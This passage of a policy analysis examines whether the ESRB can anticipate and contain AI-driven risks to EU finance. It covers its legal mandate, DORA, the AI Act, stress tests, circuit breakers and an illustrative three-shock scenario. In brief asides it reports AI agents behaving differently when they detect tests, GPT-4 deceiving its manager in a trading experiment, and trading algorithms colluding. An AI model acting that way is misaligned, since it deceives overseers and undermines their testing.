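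Lagarde has since put more weight on independence. According to ABC Color's *Lagarde: el acceso a los modelos de vanguardia de IA es seguridad nacional* (2026), she said in the October speech that keeping access to frontier models would become a fundamental matter of national security, and that Europe must therefore develop its own capabilities. In a speech published by the ECB (2025) fourteen months before the cut-off, the speaker had already warned that Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access" to foreign technology.

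Deterrence works only if the person making the decision weighs the consequences for Europe. None of the published reasons for the June order concerned Europe, whose banks lost access as a side effect. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had a formal chance to point out how the order might affect an ally's financial system.

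Another order might not be reversed as quickly. Americans had lost the models too, which gave them their own reasons to complain. If providers learn to block only foreign users, the next order could spare American customers and would meet less resistance at home. Retaliation might also come too late, because losing a model would affect a bank within hours, while chipmakers could keep using the ASML machines they already had.

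A government could also gain by only threatening to cut off access. In Vienna, Lagarde called control over access "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe" and said a partner could use it in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes. She gave no example of a partner doing so.

These replies justify having a backup, but not giving up the best foreign models. A bank can use an American model every day and keep an older open-weight one ready. Losing access might then mean a few weeks of slower work, which is better than using weaker tools all year. The backup also weakens the threat of a cutoff, since a government gains less by withholding a model its customers can manage without. Europe could build such a reserve for most banking work well before it could build a rival to Fable. Cyber defence is harder, because a year-old reserve model may miss flaws that an attacker's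 newer model finds.

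## Does AI risk fall within the ESRB's mandate and powers?

Left to themselves, banks would buy less backup than the financial system needs, so someone would have to require them to buy more. The ESRB cannot do this, because EU law gives it very wide scope to look for risks but no power to make anyone reduce them.

### What the law counts as systemic risk

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* founded the ESRB after a crisis in which supervisors had failed to see risks building up across the financial system. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176* later revised the definition of systemic risk, which is now defined as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the functioning of the internal market and the real economy of the EU or of one or more member states. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so a property crash and a runaway AI trading agent could both meet it.

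The article on the ESRB's mission is narrower, referring to systemic risks "that arise from developments within the financial system", a phrase the 2019 amendment did not change. A strict reader could argue that this excludes an attack on banks by a foreign intelligence service using an American AI model, since both the attacker and the model come from outside the financial system.

That reading is hard to defend. Banks' reliance on the same software is a development within the financial system, and it allows one flaw to hit them all. The preamble to the 2019 amendment, adopted almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, also says the ESRB should identify risks "regardless of their origin" and specifically mentions technological change. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law and doesn't create duties, but this one leaves little doubt about what lawmakers wanted.

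The definition of the financial system limits the ESRB's mandate. It covers financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructure, which includes stock exchanges but not AI developers. The ESRB can therefore study what happens to banks that use OpenAI's models, but it has no oversight of OpenAI.

Under Article 3, the ESRB gathers and analyses information, ranks systemic risks, issues warnings and recommendations, and follows them up. It also coordinates with the IMF, the FSB and authorities outside the EU. None of these tasks involves supervising firms, writing binding rules or imposing fines.

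### Thirty-seven votes

The ESRB's decisions belong to its General Board. With 27 member states, the board has 37 voting seats:

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| President and Vice-President of the ECB | 2 |
| Governors of the national central banks | 27 |
| Chairs of the three ESAs | 3 |
| Chair and two vice-chairs of the Advisory Scientific Committee | 3 |
| Chair of the Advisory Technical Committee | 1 |
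| European Commission | 1 |

Since 2019, some countries have been able to send a representative of another authority instead of their central bank governor. National supervisors and the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board attend without a vote. Members must act in the interest of the EU as a whole, and nobody with a post in a national government may sit on the board. Central bankers can hold 29 of the 37 voting seats, and no seat is reserved for a specialist in AI or computer security.

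The board can adopt a warning by simple majority, which means 19 votes if everyone takes part. Adopting a recommendation or making a warning public takes two-thirds of the votes cast, or 25. Publishing the June warning on frontier AI therefore required as much support as a recommendation would have. The voting rules don't explain why the board chose the weaker instrument, though some members may have been willing to publicise a risk but not to prescribe a remedy.

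### What "act or explain" requires

The ESRB must issue a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk. Under Articles 16 to 18 of the European Union's 2010 regulation, the ESRB may send the warning to the EU, member states or supervisors, and decides case by case whether to publish it. The recipients don't have to reply.

An ESRB recommendation obliges its recipient to respond. Suppose the ESRB recommended that ESMA find out, by the end of 2027, how many investment funds use each of the main AI models to choose trades. ESMA would have to tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of member states' governments and the Commission what it had done, and justify any failure to act. If the ESRB found the explanation inadequate, it would inform ESMA, the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament could invite Lagarde to present the ESRB's finding,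 and ESMA could ask to take part in the discussion. The procedure ends there, so ESMA would face embarrassment but no fine.

Lawmakers chose this design deliberately. They based the ESRB on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, relying on a court ruling that this power could be used to create a body that issues "non-binding supporting and framework measures". They also gave the ESRB no legal personality, so it isn't legally separate from the EU. Its influence depends on its members' standing and on publicity, which the preamble to the 2010 regulation says can encourage compliance.

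One ESRB procedure can lead to binding orders from other bodies. If the ESRB thinks an emergency may arise, it sends a confidential warning to the Council. The Council can then declare an emergency, which allows the ESAs to order national supervisors to act. This procedure is better suited to a crisis that develops over days than to an attack that spreads in hours, because the ESRB must first assess the situation and the Council must agree on a decision.

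### How technology became the ESRB's business

The ESRB's work on computer failures predates its interest in AI. In a February 2020 report on cyber risk, it said that the speed, scale and malicious intent of attacks could make an incident systemic. In December 2021 it recommended that the ESAs work with the ECB, national authorities and the ESRB itself to develop an EU-wide response to major cyber incidents. The result was the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework, which the ESRB described in its June 2026 warning as a valuable platform for sharing information and coordinating authorities.

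This is the best evidence that a recommendation can produce something useful, but it is a favourable case. The addressees were public authorities that would all want to know whom to call in a crisis, and the recommendation didn't require any company to spend money or give up a profitable supplier. It was also slow, since the ESAs did not announce the framework until July 2024, more than two and a half years later.

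Lagarde first devoted a whole speech to technology at the ESRB's conference in September 2024. She argued that macroprudential policy now had to look beyond property booms to lasting changes in how finance works. She worried that AI suppliers could become too big to fail and that a hostile state might need only one critical weakness to do damage. She said existing tools might not be enough and that "larger buffers are not always the right answer".

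At the next conference, Lagarde took a more traditional line in *Cutting through the noise* (2025), comparing regulators to a submarine crew listening for familiar echoes in a noisy sea. She argued that new kinds of finance nearly always perform old functions and carry old risks, and that the tools for containing those risks remain familiar: capital, liquidity, reliable data and secure infrastructure. She applied this argument to stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, and did not mention AI.

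Lagarde's speeches agree more than their tone suggests. AI may create few new types of risk: an outage at an AI provider is an operational risk, which was on her 2025 list of enduring risks, and quant funds ran into trouble in 2007 because they used similar models. But a familiar risk can still come from a company that the usual tools don't reach, the problem she raised in 2024.

Lagarde (2025) did not name AI in her prepared remarks to parliament in December 2025 either (*Hearing at the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*), but she explained how the ESRB chooses its subjects. She told the committee that financial stability "is about what could happen, not what is likely to happen". The board therefore has good reason to examine AI scenarios that most people would call far-fetched, and a scenario's appearance in an ESRB document is weak evidence of how probable it is.

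In its annual report for the year to March 2026, the ESRB discussed AI mainly as an investment boom. It said optimism about AI had pushed up technology shares, and disappointment could bring them down sharply, with effects in Europe. It listed cyber incidents as another risk and mentioned its scientific committee's study of AI as forward-looking work. The June warning was therefore a considerable change of emphasis within three months, but it covers only cyber risk. The ESRB's main work on trading agents and similar models is still the scientific committee's study, and the committee doesn't speak for the board.

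### Why capital buffers fit badly

The best-known macroprudential tool is the countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities require banks to build up extra capital while lending is booming, and lift the requirement when losses arrive. The ESRB comments on these decisions but does not make them.

A capital buffer would help a bank absorb losses caused by AI. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 1% buffer. If a faulty model caused €300 million in bad loans, the €1 billion buffer would cover the loss three times over. But if an attack stopped the bank from sending payments for four days, the buffer would not get its payment systems working again, and other banks would still be waiting for their money.

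Buffers are also slow to build and poorly suited to this problem. Banks normally get a year to meet an increase, and AI models' cyber capabilities can improve a lot in that time. A bank with its own carefully tested model would have to hold the same countercyclical buffer as one that shared a model with half its competitors, so the buffer would give neither a reason to diversify. An authority could in theory require banks to hold more capital if they rely on a popular provider, but it would need to know which banks use which models and have a fair way to measure how similar two models are.

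IMF head Kristalina Georgieva raised the same doubt on 3 December 2026 at a joint conference with China's central bank. According to *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026), she thought capital requirements and concentration limits helped prevent systemic risk from building up, but asked whether they were strong and broad enough for the speed and scale of AI.

### Who can give orders?

Binding power over AI in finance is spread among several authorities:

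| Source of risk | What the ESRB can do | Who can give binding orders |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agents at banks and funds | Warn, or recommend action by supervisors | National market authorities, and the ECB for large banks |
| A cloud company that many firms share | Recommend action by the ESAs or supervisors | The ESAs on inspections; supervisors on whether firms may keep using it |
| The developer of a frontier model | Recommend a change in EU law to the Commission | The Commission, under the AI Act |
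| A US export order | Warn, and consult US authorities | The US government |

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, funds and exchanges to manage their IT risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their IT contracts. Supervisors can enforce these requirements.

DORA also lets the ESAs designate some third-party providers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on it. It is therefore easier for the ESAs to examine a cloud company through which a bank rents a frontier model than to examine the model's developer.

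The ESAs' strongest power is to demand information and access. A critical provider that refuses faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The ESAs can also recommend changes in how a provider runs its systems, but the provider may decline and give its reasons. As a last resort, supervisors can then order the financial firms they oversee to suspend or stop using the provider. If forty banks relied on it, that order could cause the sudden rush to a substitute that supervisors most want to avoid, so the threat is more credible against a small provider than a large one.

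Lagarde described DORA in 2024 as microprudential legislation. This is mostly right, because once the ESAs have decided that a provider is critical, they look mainly at how well it manages its own risks. But when they decide which providers are critical, they must consider how a provider's failure would affect financial services as a whole, and the ESRB has an observer in the forum that helps them with this work.

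The AI Act works from the other direction, starting with the technology. It became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages:

- Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, including documenting their models.
- The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
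- Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to as late as December 2027, so the original date is no longer a safe guide.

The ESRB noted in its warning that the AI Act can apply to developers outside the EU and sets stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". That phrase is misleading in a financial context, because the Act uses it to mean large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A frontier model can therefore carry systemic risk under the Act even if no bank has ever used it, while a small, older model that every bank in Europe uses to sort payment alerts could be a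 systemic risk in the ESRB's sense and escape the stricter rules.

### What falls between the two laws

Neither DORA nor the AI Act limits how many firms may rely on the same model. DORA requires each firm to consider its own dependence on a provider, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the dangers those models create. Twenty funds could therefore comply with both laws while using models that would lead them all to sell in the same hour.

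The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Older EU securities rules do require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. A firm can use this ability to stop a malfunctioning agent, but it is less useful when every agent is working as intended and their combined sales are the problem.

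No EU law can guarantee access to an American model. DORA requires critical providers from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there, which the ESAs can inspect, but a US export order would still bind the American parent. In its warning of 25 June, adopted thirteen days into the suspension of Fable and Mythos, the ESRB called for measures to give the EU adequate access to new frontier models. It also said that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

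Shared software is a smaller gap, and the EU is already closing part of it. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to build security into their products and deal with flaws throughout their products' lives. Until then, much depends on banks' contracts and the goodwill of the people who maintain the code.

### Are the existing supervisors enough?

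Supervisors with binding powers are already acting. The ECB has tested banks' ability to recover from an attack and demanded action plans, and the ESAs are questioning critical providers. Many of these authorities' leaders also sit on the ESRB's board, which Lagarde chairs while running the ECB, so the board often recommends action to institutions led by its own members. Those leaders can use their existing powers if they agree with a recommendation. A binding vote over their objections might only move the dispute to court.

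Orders from the ESRB could also conflict with the ECB's. The ECB might want a bank to stay with the AI provider whose security it had tested, while the ESRB wanted the bank to move so that fewer firms shared that provider. Under the present arrangement, the ECB decides which risk matters more, and it would have to deal with the bank if it failed.

Respondents to a 2016 public consultation generally considered the ESRB's mandate and tasks appropriate, according to a Commission document published by EU Monitor. But the consultation took place long before banks had generative AI, so it is weak evidence of whether the mandate suits the technology.

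The argument for giving the ESRB more power starts with its limited access to data. The ESRB is meant to notice when firms under different supervisors rely on the same model, but it depends on other authorities for the information. Under Article 15 of its founding regulation, it normally receives figures that don't identify individual firms. To get firm-level data, it must justify the request and consult the relevant European Supervisory Authority, which can send the request back for more justification. It can obtain only information that the other authorities already have a legal right to see, and it can't ask an AI company for a list of its customers.

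This matters because totals can hide the overlap. If the ESRB learns that 60% of banks use model A and 60% of funds use model B, it would still need firm-level records to tell whether the banks that use A are the main lenders to the funds that use B. If they are, a fault in either model would hurt the same group of linked firms.

Lagarde asked EU lawmakers in August 2024 to remove barriers to data-sharing between the ESRB and the ESAs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2088* (2025) met only part of this request. It obliges the ESRB to pass information to other authorities entitled to it, but gives the ESRB no new right to collect any. By 11 November 2027 the ESRB must report to the Commission on the legal obstacles that prevent it from exchanging information. The Commission can then propose changes, which the Parliament and the Council would have to negotiate. Full access is therefore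 unlikely before 2028.

Central Banking reported that supervisors at the 2024 ESRB conference called for more authority. That could mean several different powers, some much more disruptive than others. A right to demand data from AI providers would intrude on a few companies without changing what any bank may do. Letting the ESRB require the ESAs to consider a provider for the critical list would go further. A power to order firms to diversify would be the most disruptive and the most open to legal challenge. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice upheld ESMA's power to restrict short selling in a crisis partly because the law set tight conditions on its use. A general power to order any measure needed for financial stability would be much harder to defend.

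The ESRB has responded to calls for reform by changing its methods, without any new legal power. After a high-level group reviewed its work, the board agreed in June 2025 to assess the financial system as a whole and to look at activities as well as types of firm, according to its annual report.

The ESRB also hasn't yet issued a formal recommendation on AI, the strongest power it has there. It did so on stablecoins within the same reporting year that Lagarde warned, in September 2025, about coins issued jointly by companies inside and outside the EU. That recommendation asked the Commission to treat such schemes as not permitted under current law, or else to develop safeguards. A recommendation on AI could ask the ECB and the ESAs to report by a fixed date which models and providers their firms share. The Commission enforces the AI Act, so the ESRB could also ask it to propose changing the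 law to take account of how much the financial sector depends on a model, as well as the model's size. Any institution that refused would have to explain why to the European Parliament. If the explanations were weak and nothing changed, the case for binding powers would be much stronger.

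## What would it take to anticipate AI risk?

If the ECB and the ESAs reported which AI models Europe's banks and funds share, the ESRB would know where one failure could hurt many firms, but not how likely the failure was or how the firms would react. Authorities need other tools to answer those questions, and most of those designed for AI are still proposals or experiments.

### Why there is so little to go on

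Supervisors can estimate losses on mortgages from decades of defaults. They have no such record for AI, which has never caused a financial crisis, and they can learn little from years without one. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven crisis is the same every year. After ten years without a crisis, a statistician using the usual 95% standard could rule out only an annual chance above about 26%, and even that assumes the technology stayed the same throughout.

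AI changes much faster than supervisors collect data. When banks answer the ECB's postponed IT questionnaire in February 2027, about 17 months will have passed since the last one. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the security tasks that models can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, admitted in her June speech *Agents of change* that the spring's advances had surprised central bankers, and told them to prepare for more.

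Supervisors also know more about each firm's weaknesses than about the weaknesses firms share. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders. The figure doesn't show how many of those lenders have the same deficiency.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast puts a probability on an event, such as a 3% chance that a large AI provider will be out of service for a week next year. Scenario analysis assumes the outage happens and works through the consequences, without estimating how likely it is. A stress test adds numbers and often a pass mark. A bank might have to show that it could still process 90% of its payments during the outage.

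Lagarde (2026) argued in Bologna in March that the world was moving from risks people could measure to "genuine uncertainty". She said recent shocks were changing the structure of the economy and making traditional forecasting less reliable, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. If she is right, the ESRB should rely more on scenarios. It would still need probabilities to decide which scenarios deserve attention and how much to spend on them.

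In 2026 the ECB used a reverse stress test, which partly gets around this problem. The supervisor fixes the damage and the bank works out what could cause it. *Πέρασαν οι τράπεζες το γεωπολιτικό stress test της ΕΚΤ* (Χαλδούπης, 2026) reported that the ECB chose a fall of three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio, and banks described the geopolitical events that would produce it. A bank with a ratio of 15% had to explain how it might fall to 12%. The ECB thought some of the answers were too optimistic, according to Euro2day's *Πέρασαν οι τράπεζες το γεωπολιτικό τεστ* (2026).

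An AI version of the geopolitical test could ask each bank what would stop it from making payments for two days. A supervisor who compared a hundred answers might discover that forty banks named the same supplier, which no single answer would show. Overly optimistic answers would be harder to spot than in the geopolitical test, because the supervisor would have no past AI crisis to compare them with.

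### Finding out who relies on what

Under DORA, firms already keep registers of their IT contracts, which list their providers, the services they buy and the business functions those services support. The authorities collect these registers every year, but the forms have no field for which AI model or version a firm runs. A bank that rents a frontier model through a cloud company may therefore look like any other customer of that company, and a bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract to list. The AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, but private firms that only use such a system don't have to register.

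The simplest improvement would be to add each AI model's name, version and task to the DORA register. Firms could also report changes to critical uses within days instead of waiting for the annual collection. The EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system, so the ESAs have reason to want this information.

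Authorities could also look for shared reliance in firms' behaviour. EU market authorities already receive reports of most trades, usually by the next working day. With these, a supervisor could run the calculation about twenty forecasters backwards. Let s² be the variance of each firm's daily net purchases of an asset, after adjusting for the firm's size, and let V be the variance of the average across n firms. The average correlation between firms is then:

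r = (nV/s² − 1)/(n − 1)

If there are twenty firms and V is 0.43s², r is 0.4. If V rises to 0.62s² over a year, r has risen to 0.6 and the firms are trading more alike. The supervisor can detect this without seeing any of their models, but can't tell from V why it happened. The firms may have bought the same AI system, or they may have all reacted to the same interest-rate news. Comparing firms that share a model with firms that don't would help tell these explanations apart, which is another reason to improve the register.

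With the ECB, the ESRB recently added geopolitical indicators to its monitoring of financial stability, and both called for better data and scenario analysis, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB warns geopolitical fragmentation amplifies financial strain*. Wars and tariffs have a long statistical record, but comparable indicators for AI would start with almost none.

### Testing the whole system

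The EU-wide bank stress test applies the same scenario to each large bank and compares the results. The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the test, and the ESRB draws up the adverse scenario. The test has traditionally assumed that banks don't change their balance sheets during the crisis. This makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out the asset sales and refusals to lend that spread one firm's problems through the financial system.

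A system-wide test includes those reactions. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked around fifty banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a hypothetical market shock. It worked out how their combined actions would affect the market and then asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks didn't intend to make, which no test of a single firm could have revealed.

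Breeden thinks AI makes such exercises more important. AI also makes them harder to run, because a fund's staff may not know what their trading agent would do in a crash. One answer is to put the agents themselves into a simulated market. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with this in Project Logos to find out which design features lead agents to herd. The project may show which designs to avoid, but agents can behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in the simulation would be weak evidence of safety.

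Breeden also wants authorities to consider simultaneous disruption at several firms more likely than they did before, and to get better at testing its effects in advance. The ECB's cyber test of 109 banks, by contrast, examined how each bank would recover.

Some of her suggestions don't depend on predicting the cause of a crisis. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an outage, and whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems on empty machines. As a model for the first idea, she cited Power Banking, a programme that Ukraine's central bank launched in 2022 to keep banking services running during blackouts. Such an arrangement would be expensive to keep ready, and Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported that she compared it to deposit insurance.

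### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes. European exchanges mostly pause trading in one share at a time. A kill switch cuts off a particular firm or program and leaves the rest of the market open.

Breeden asked whether markets need a similar switch for AI that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised it as a question for research, and no such switch for AI is in use.

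The flash crash of 2010 is the best argument for trading pauses. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. An automatic pause can therefore work even when people are too slow to intervene.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Many investors seem to have sold early because they feared the market would close before they could sell, which pushed prices closer to the limit. After the breaker closed the market twice in four days, the authorities suspended it. AI agents might learn to anticipate a limit in the same way, and faster than those investors did.

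A kill switch for one AI model could make a sell-off worse, because it stops the model's agents from buying as well as selling. Suppose investors want to sell €100 million of a share and others want to buy €80 million, which leaves €20 million of selling without a buyer. Agents using model X account for €30 million of the selling and €40 million of the buying. If the authority switches them off, €70 million of selling meets €40 million of buying, and the gap grows to €30 million. The switch would help if the agents were mostly sellers, but the authority would have to know that within minutes. EU trade reports include a code for the algorithm behind each decision, but the code doesn't identify the AI model the algorithm uses.

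### The scientific committee's proposals

The ESRB's academic advisers prefer a set of smaller changes to a single new instrument. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) describes their approach as "thoughtful and measured". Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to review competition and consumer protection policy, and they make several proposals for financial regulation:

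- **Existing safeguards.** Authorities would recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements, improve circuit breakers, adjust central bank lending facilities and update the rules on insider trading and market abuse.
- **Transparency.** Labels on financial products would tell customers about the use of AI.
- **Responsibility.** AI providers and users would need "skin in the game", meaning that they would bear some of the losses they caused. Users would also need enough expertise.
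- **Supervision.** Supervisors would get more staff, better technology and closer cooperation across borders.

These are still proposals. Updating the market abuse rules could help with trading programs that learn to collude without an agreement. The labels would do less for stability. If twenty funds were all labelled "uses AI", nobody could tell from the labels that they used the same model, so the labels would have to name it.

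Making providers pay for losses would give them a reason to test their models more carefully. But a shared model could cause losses at hundreds of firms in one week, and a provider liable for all of them might go bankrupt and take the model offline. Regulators would need to cap the liability or require insurance, and insurers would face the same lack of data as supervisors.

### Supervisors with their own AI

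Central banks can also use AI to look for risks. Breeden suggested that AI agents could combine many kinds of data, produce scenarios of what might go wrong and possibly test them on a "digital twin", a computer model of the financial system in which simulated firms react to one another. Existing staff could then examine hundreds of scenarios instead of a handful.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, wants authorities to go further by building their own AI systems and connecting them directly to private firms' systems. A central bank could then ask a firm's system how it would respond to a planned measure, or watch for trouble across many firms at once. He also favours emergency lending that starts automatically when markets meet set conditions, because officials who need a weekend to agree on a rescue may be too slow for AI-driven markets. Investors also have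 less reason to run if they know the money will arrive.

A drawback of the automatic lending is that traders who know exactly when the central bank will step in can take larger risks up to that point. A firm's agent could also mislead the supervisor over the direct links, as GPT-4 misled its manager in Apollo Research's trading experiment. Tobias Adrian of the IMF told central bankers in June that supervisors would struggle to assess lending decisions by agents whose reasoning they couldn't explain, Reuters reported.

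A supervisor's AI could also have the same blind spots as the banks' AI, particularly if the supervisor and the banks rent the same model. They could also all lose access to it on the same day. Authorities should therefore run at least part of their monitoring on a different model that they control, even if it is less capable.

### A bad week

An invented example shows why the whole system can be in trouble even when no single authority sees much wrong. A fund owns €1 billion of shares and has borrowed €600 million from Bank A, a large bank that the ECB supervises. The loan may not exceed 60% of the shares' value. The fund also keeps €50 million in cash at Bank B, a smaller bank in another country, where a national authority supervises it.

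On Monday, poor results at a large US AI company push share prices down by 8%. The fund's shares are now worth €920 million, so it can owe at most €552 million and has to repay €48 million, which it has in cash.

That night, attackers use a frontier model to break into Bank B, which can no longer send payments. Its engineers start using the same model to find the damage and expect to finish in a day. Bank A agrees to wait.

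On Tuesday the US government learns how the attackers got in and orders the provider to suspend the model. Bank B's engineers have to search by hand, which will take three days. Bank A won't wait, so the fund sells €120 million of shares and uses the proceeds to repay part of the loan. It has to sell two and a half times what it owed, because each sale also reduces the value of the shares that secure the loan. If fifty similar funds do the same, they sell €6 billion of shares in a falling market. Prices drop further, and other funds reach their limits.

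The market fall made the payment due, the attack blocked it, and the loss of the model made the delay too long for Bank A. If any one of these had not happened, the fund would not have had to sell.

| Authority | What it would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Market authority | Funds selling shares after bad news | The funds have cash they can't reach |
| ECB, supervising Bank A | A borrower repaying a well-secured loan | The repayment is pushing share prices down |
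| National supervisor of Bank B | A solvent bank with an outage and a recovery plan | Its customers owe money elsewhere this week |
| Central banks running the payment system | Money piling up at Bank B and running short elsewhere | Blocked payments are causing share sales |
| ESAs, overseeing IT providers | An AI company obeying a US order | Bank B was using the model to repair its systems |

The easiest remedy would be for Bank A to wait two more days, since the fund's money is safe. Someone would have to tell the bank that by Tuesday afternoon. The authorities wouldn't need new legal powers to do this, but they would need a quick way to combine what they know. The EU's framework for coordinating responses to major cyber incidents could bring some of them together, though it would help only if the market authorities and the people following the US order also took part.

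Whether it is reasonable to plan for three shocks at once depends heavily on how the risks are linked. Suppose each shock has a 2% chance of happening in a given month. If they were unrelated, all three would happen in the same month about once in 10,000 years. But an attack that uses a frontier model gives a government a reason to suspend the model, and the news could frighten investors. If an attack led to a suspension one time in five and to a market fall one time in four, the three would coincide about once in 83 years. These probabilities, like the fund, are invented for illustration.

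### What the ESRB concluded in December

In early December the ESRB also warned of several shocks arriving together, but not the same three Lagarde had described in October. It was worried about cyberattacks, a sharp fall in the value of US AI companies and worsening public finances in the largest economies, according to Κρεμμύδας (*ESRB*, 4 December 2026). The phrase "triple shock" comes from the iefimerida.gr headline *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026).

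The ESRB ranked cyber risk as the top systemic threat to the EU's financial system. It urged banks to spend more on cybersecurity and warned, a day before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings, that progress in AI could weaken encryption. It was also concerned that US technology firms were borrowing more, sometimes through opaque or circular deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. If investors lost confidence, shares and corporate bonds could fall quickly, and governments with large debts would have less money to limit the damage.

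Κρεμμύδας also reports that the ESRB considered Europe's economy and financial system remarkably resilient and lowered its assessment of some credit and macroeconomic risks, citing strong employment, company profits and the capital held by banks and insurers.

The "new stress tests" in the Greek headlines are the next round of the EU-wide bank test. The ESRB expects to finish the adverse scenario by mid-January 2027. The scenario could include a collapse in AI shares fairly easily, because the test already covers falling markets. An outage at a shared AI provider would be harder, because the test measures capital losses, not whether a bank can still make payments.

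The ECB had reached similar conclusions two weeks earlier. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists rising cyber threats, heavy reliance on a few providers and very ambitious earnings expectations for AI firms as risks. The ECB also warned that a change in how investors see AI could cause prices to fall abruptly, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

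Cyberattack is the only one of Lagarde's three October concerns that is prominent in the December assessment, as reported. The market risk it describes is an ordinary boom and bust in overvalued AI companies, which could happen even if no bank or fund let an AI agent trade. The ESRB may be giving priority to the dangers with the best evidence, which would be sensible, but monitoring of trading agents and shared models still lags behind the concerns she raised.

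### The price of acting early

Early warnings of rare events are mostly false alarms, even when the warning system is good. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 90% of crises and in only 10% of calm quarters, and a crisis starts in one quarter out of a hundred. In 1,000 quarters it would correctly warn of nine crises and give 99 false alarms, so only one warning in twelve would be right. A response that would prevent €12 billion of damage is then worth making only if it costs less than €1 billion each time. Calling a meeting or running a drill would cost far less than that, but making every bank stop using a popular model might cost more. Repeated false alarms could also lead firms to ignore the ESRB.

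Caution about AI can leave banks exposed. Breeden noted that open models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that attackers can get around their safeguards. If a supervisor required six months of testing before a bank could use a new defensive model, criminals might have a comparable model by the time the bank could use it. Rules on AI should therefore distinguish between a tool that searches a bank's code for flaws and an agent that can move the bank's money.

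Rule-makers can also prepare for the wrong danger. In 2024 Lagarde worried about AI suppliers becoming too big to fail, but by June 2026 the ESRB's most urgent concern was attackers using frontier models. Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote the study of trading programs that learned to hold back, told the June meeting that algorithms can also coordinate to inflate a bubble and profit from the crash, Reuters reported. Position limits designed for programs that hold back might do little to stop programs that inflate bubbles. The direction of the risk is also uncertain. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management told the same audience that AI would affect financial stability whether it delivered more than people expected or less.

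This is a good reason to start with measures that are cheap, useful against several dangers and easy to reverse. A better register would help with outages, herding and export bans, and authorities could drop any question from it that proved useless. Joint exercises and tested backups have similar advantages. Limits on how many firms may use one model are much harder to justify before anyone has measured how similarly the firms behave, and they could be difficult to remove once a market had grown up around the second-choice suppliers.

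Waiting for complete data would be a mistake where an attack could come before the data does. On 3 December, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A supervisor could follow that advice by asking the largest banks this month for a rough list of the AI models their critical services depend on.

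## Could rival states agree on limits for frontier AI?

European supervisors can ask their own banks which models they use, but managing the models themselves would take cooperation among the countries that lead in AI. Lagarde's October case for this, as Anadolu Ajansı reported it, can be set out in four steps:

1. Frontier models create risks that cross borders, so a law such as the EU's AI Act can't contain them on its own.
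2. Rivals can restrain a dangerous technology while they go on competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.
3. Every leading country gains from protecting critical systems and keeping powerful AI away from malicious actors.
4. The United States would therefore be short-sighted to see a global agreement only as a brake on its lead.

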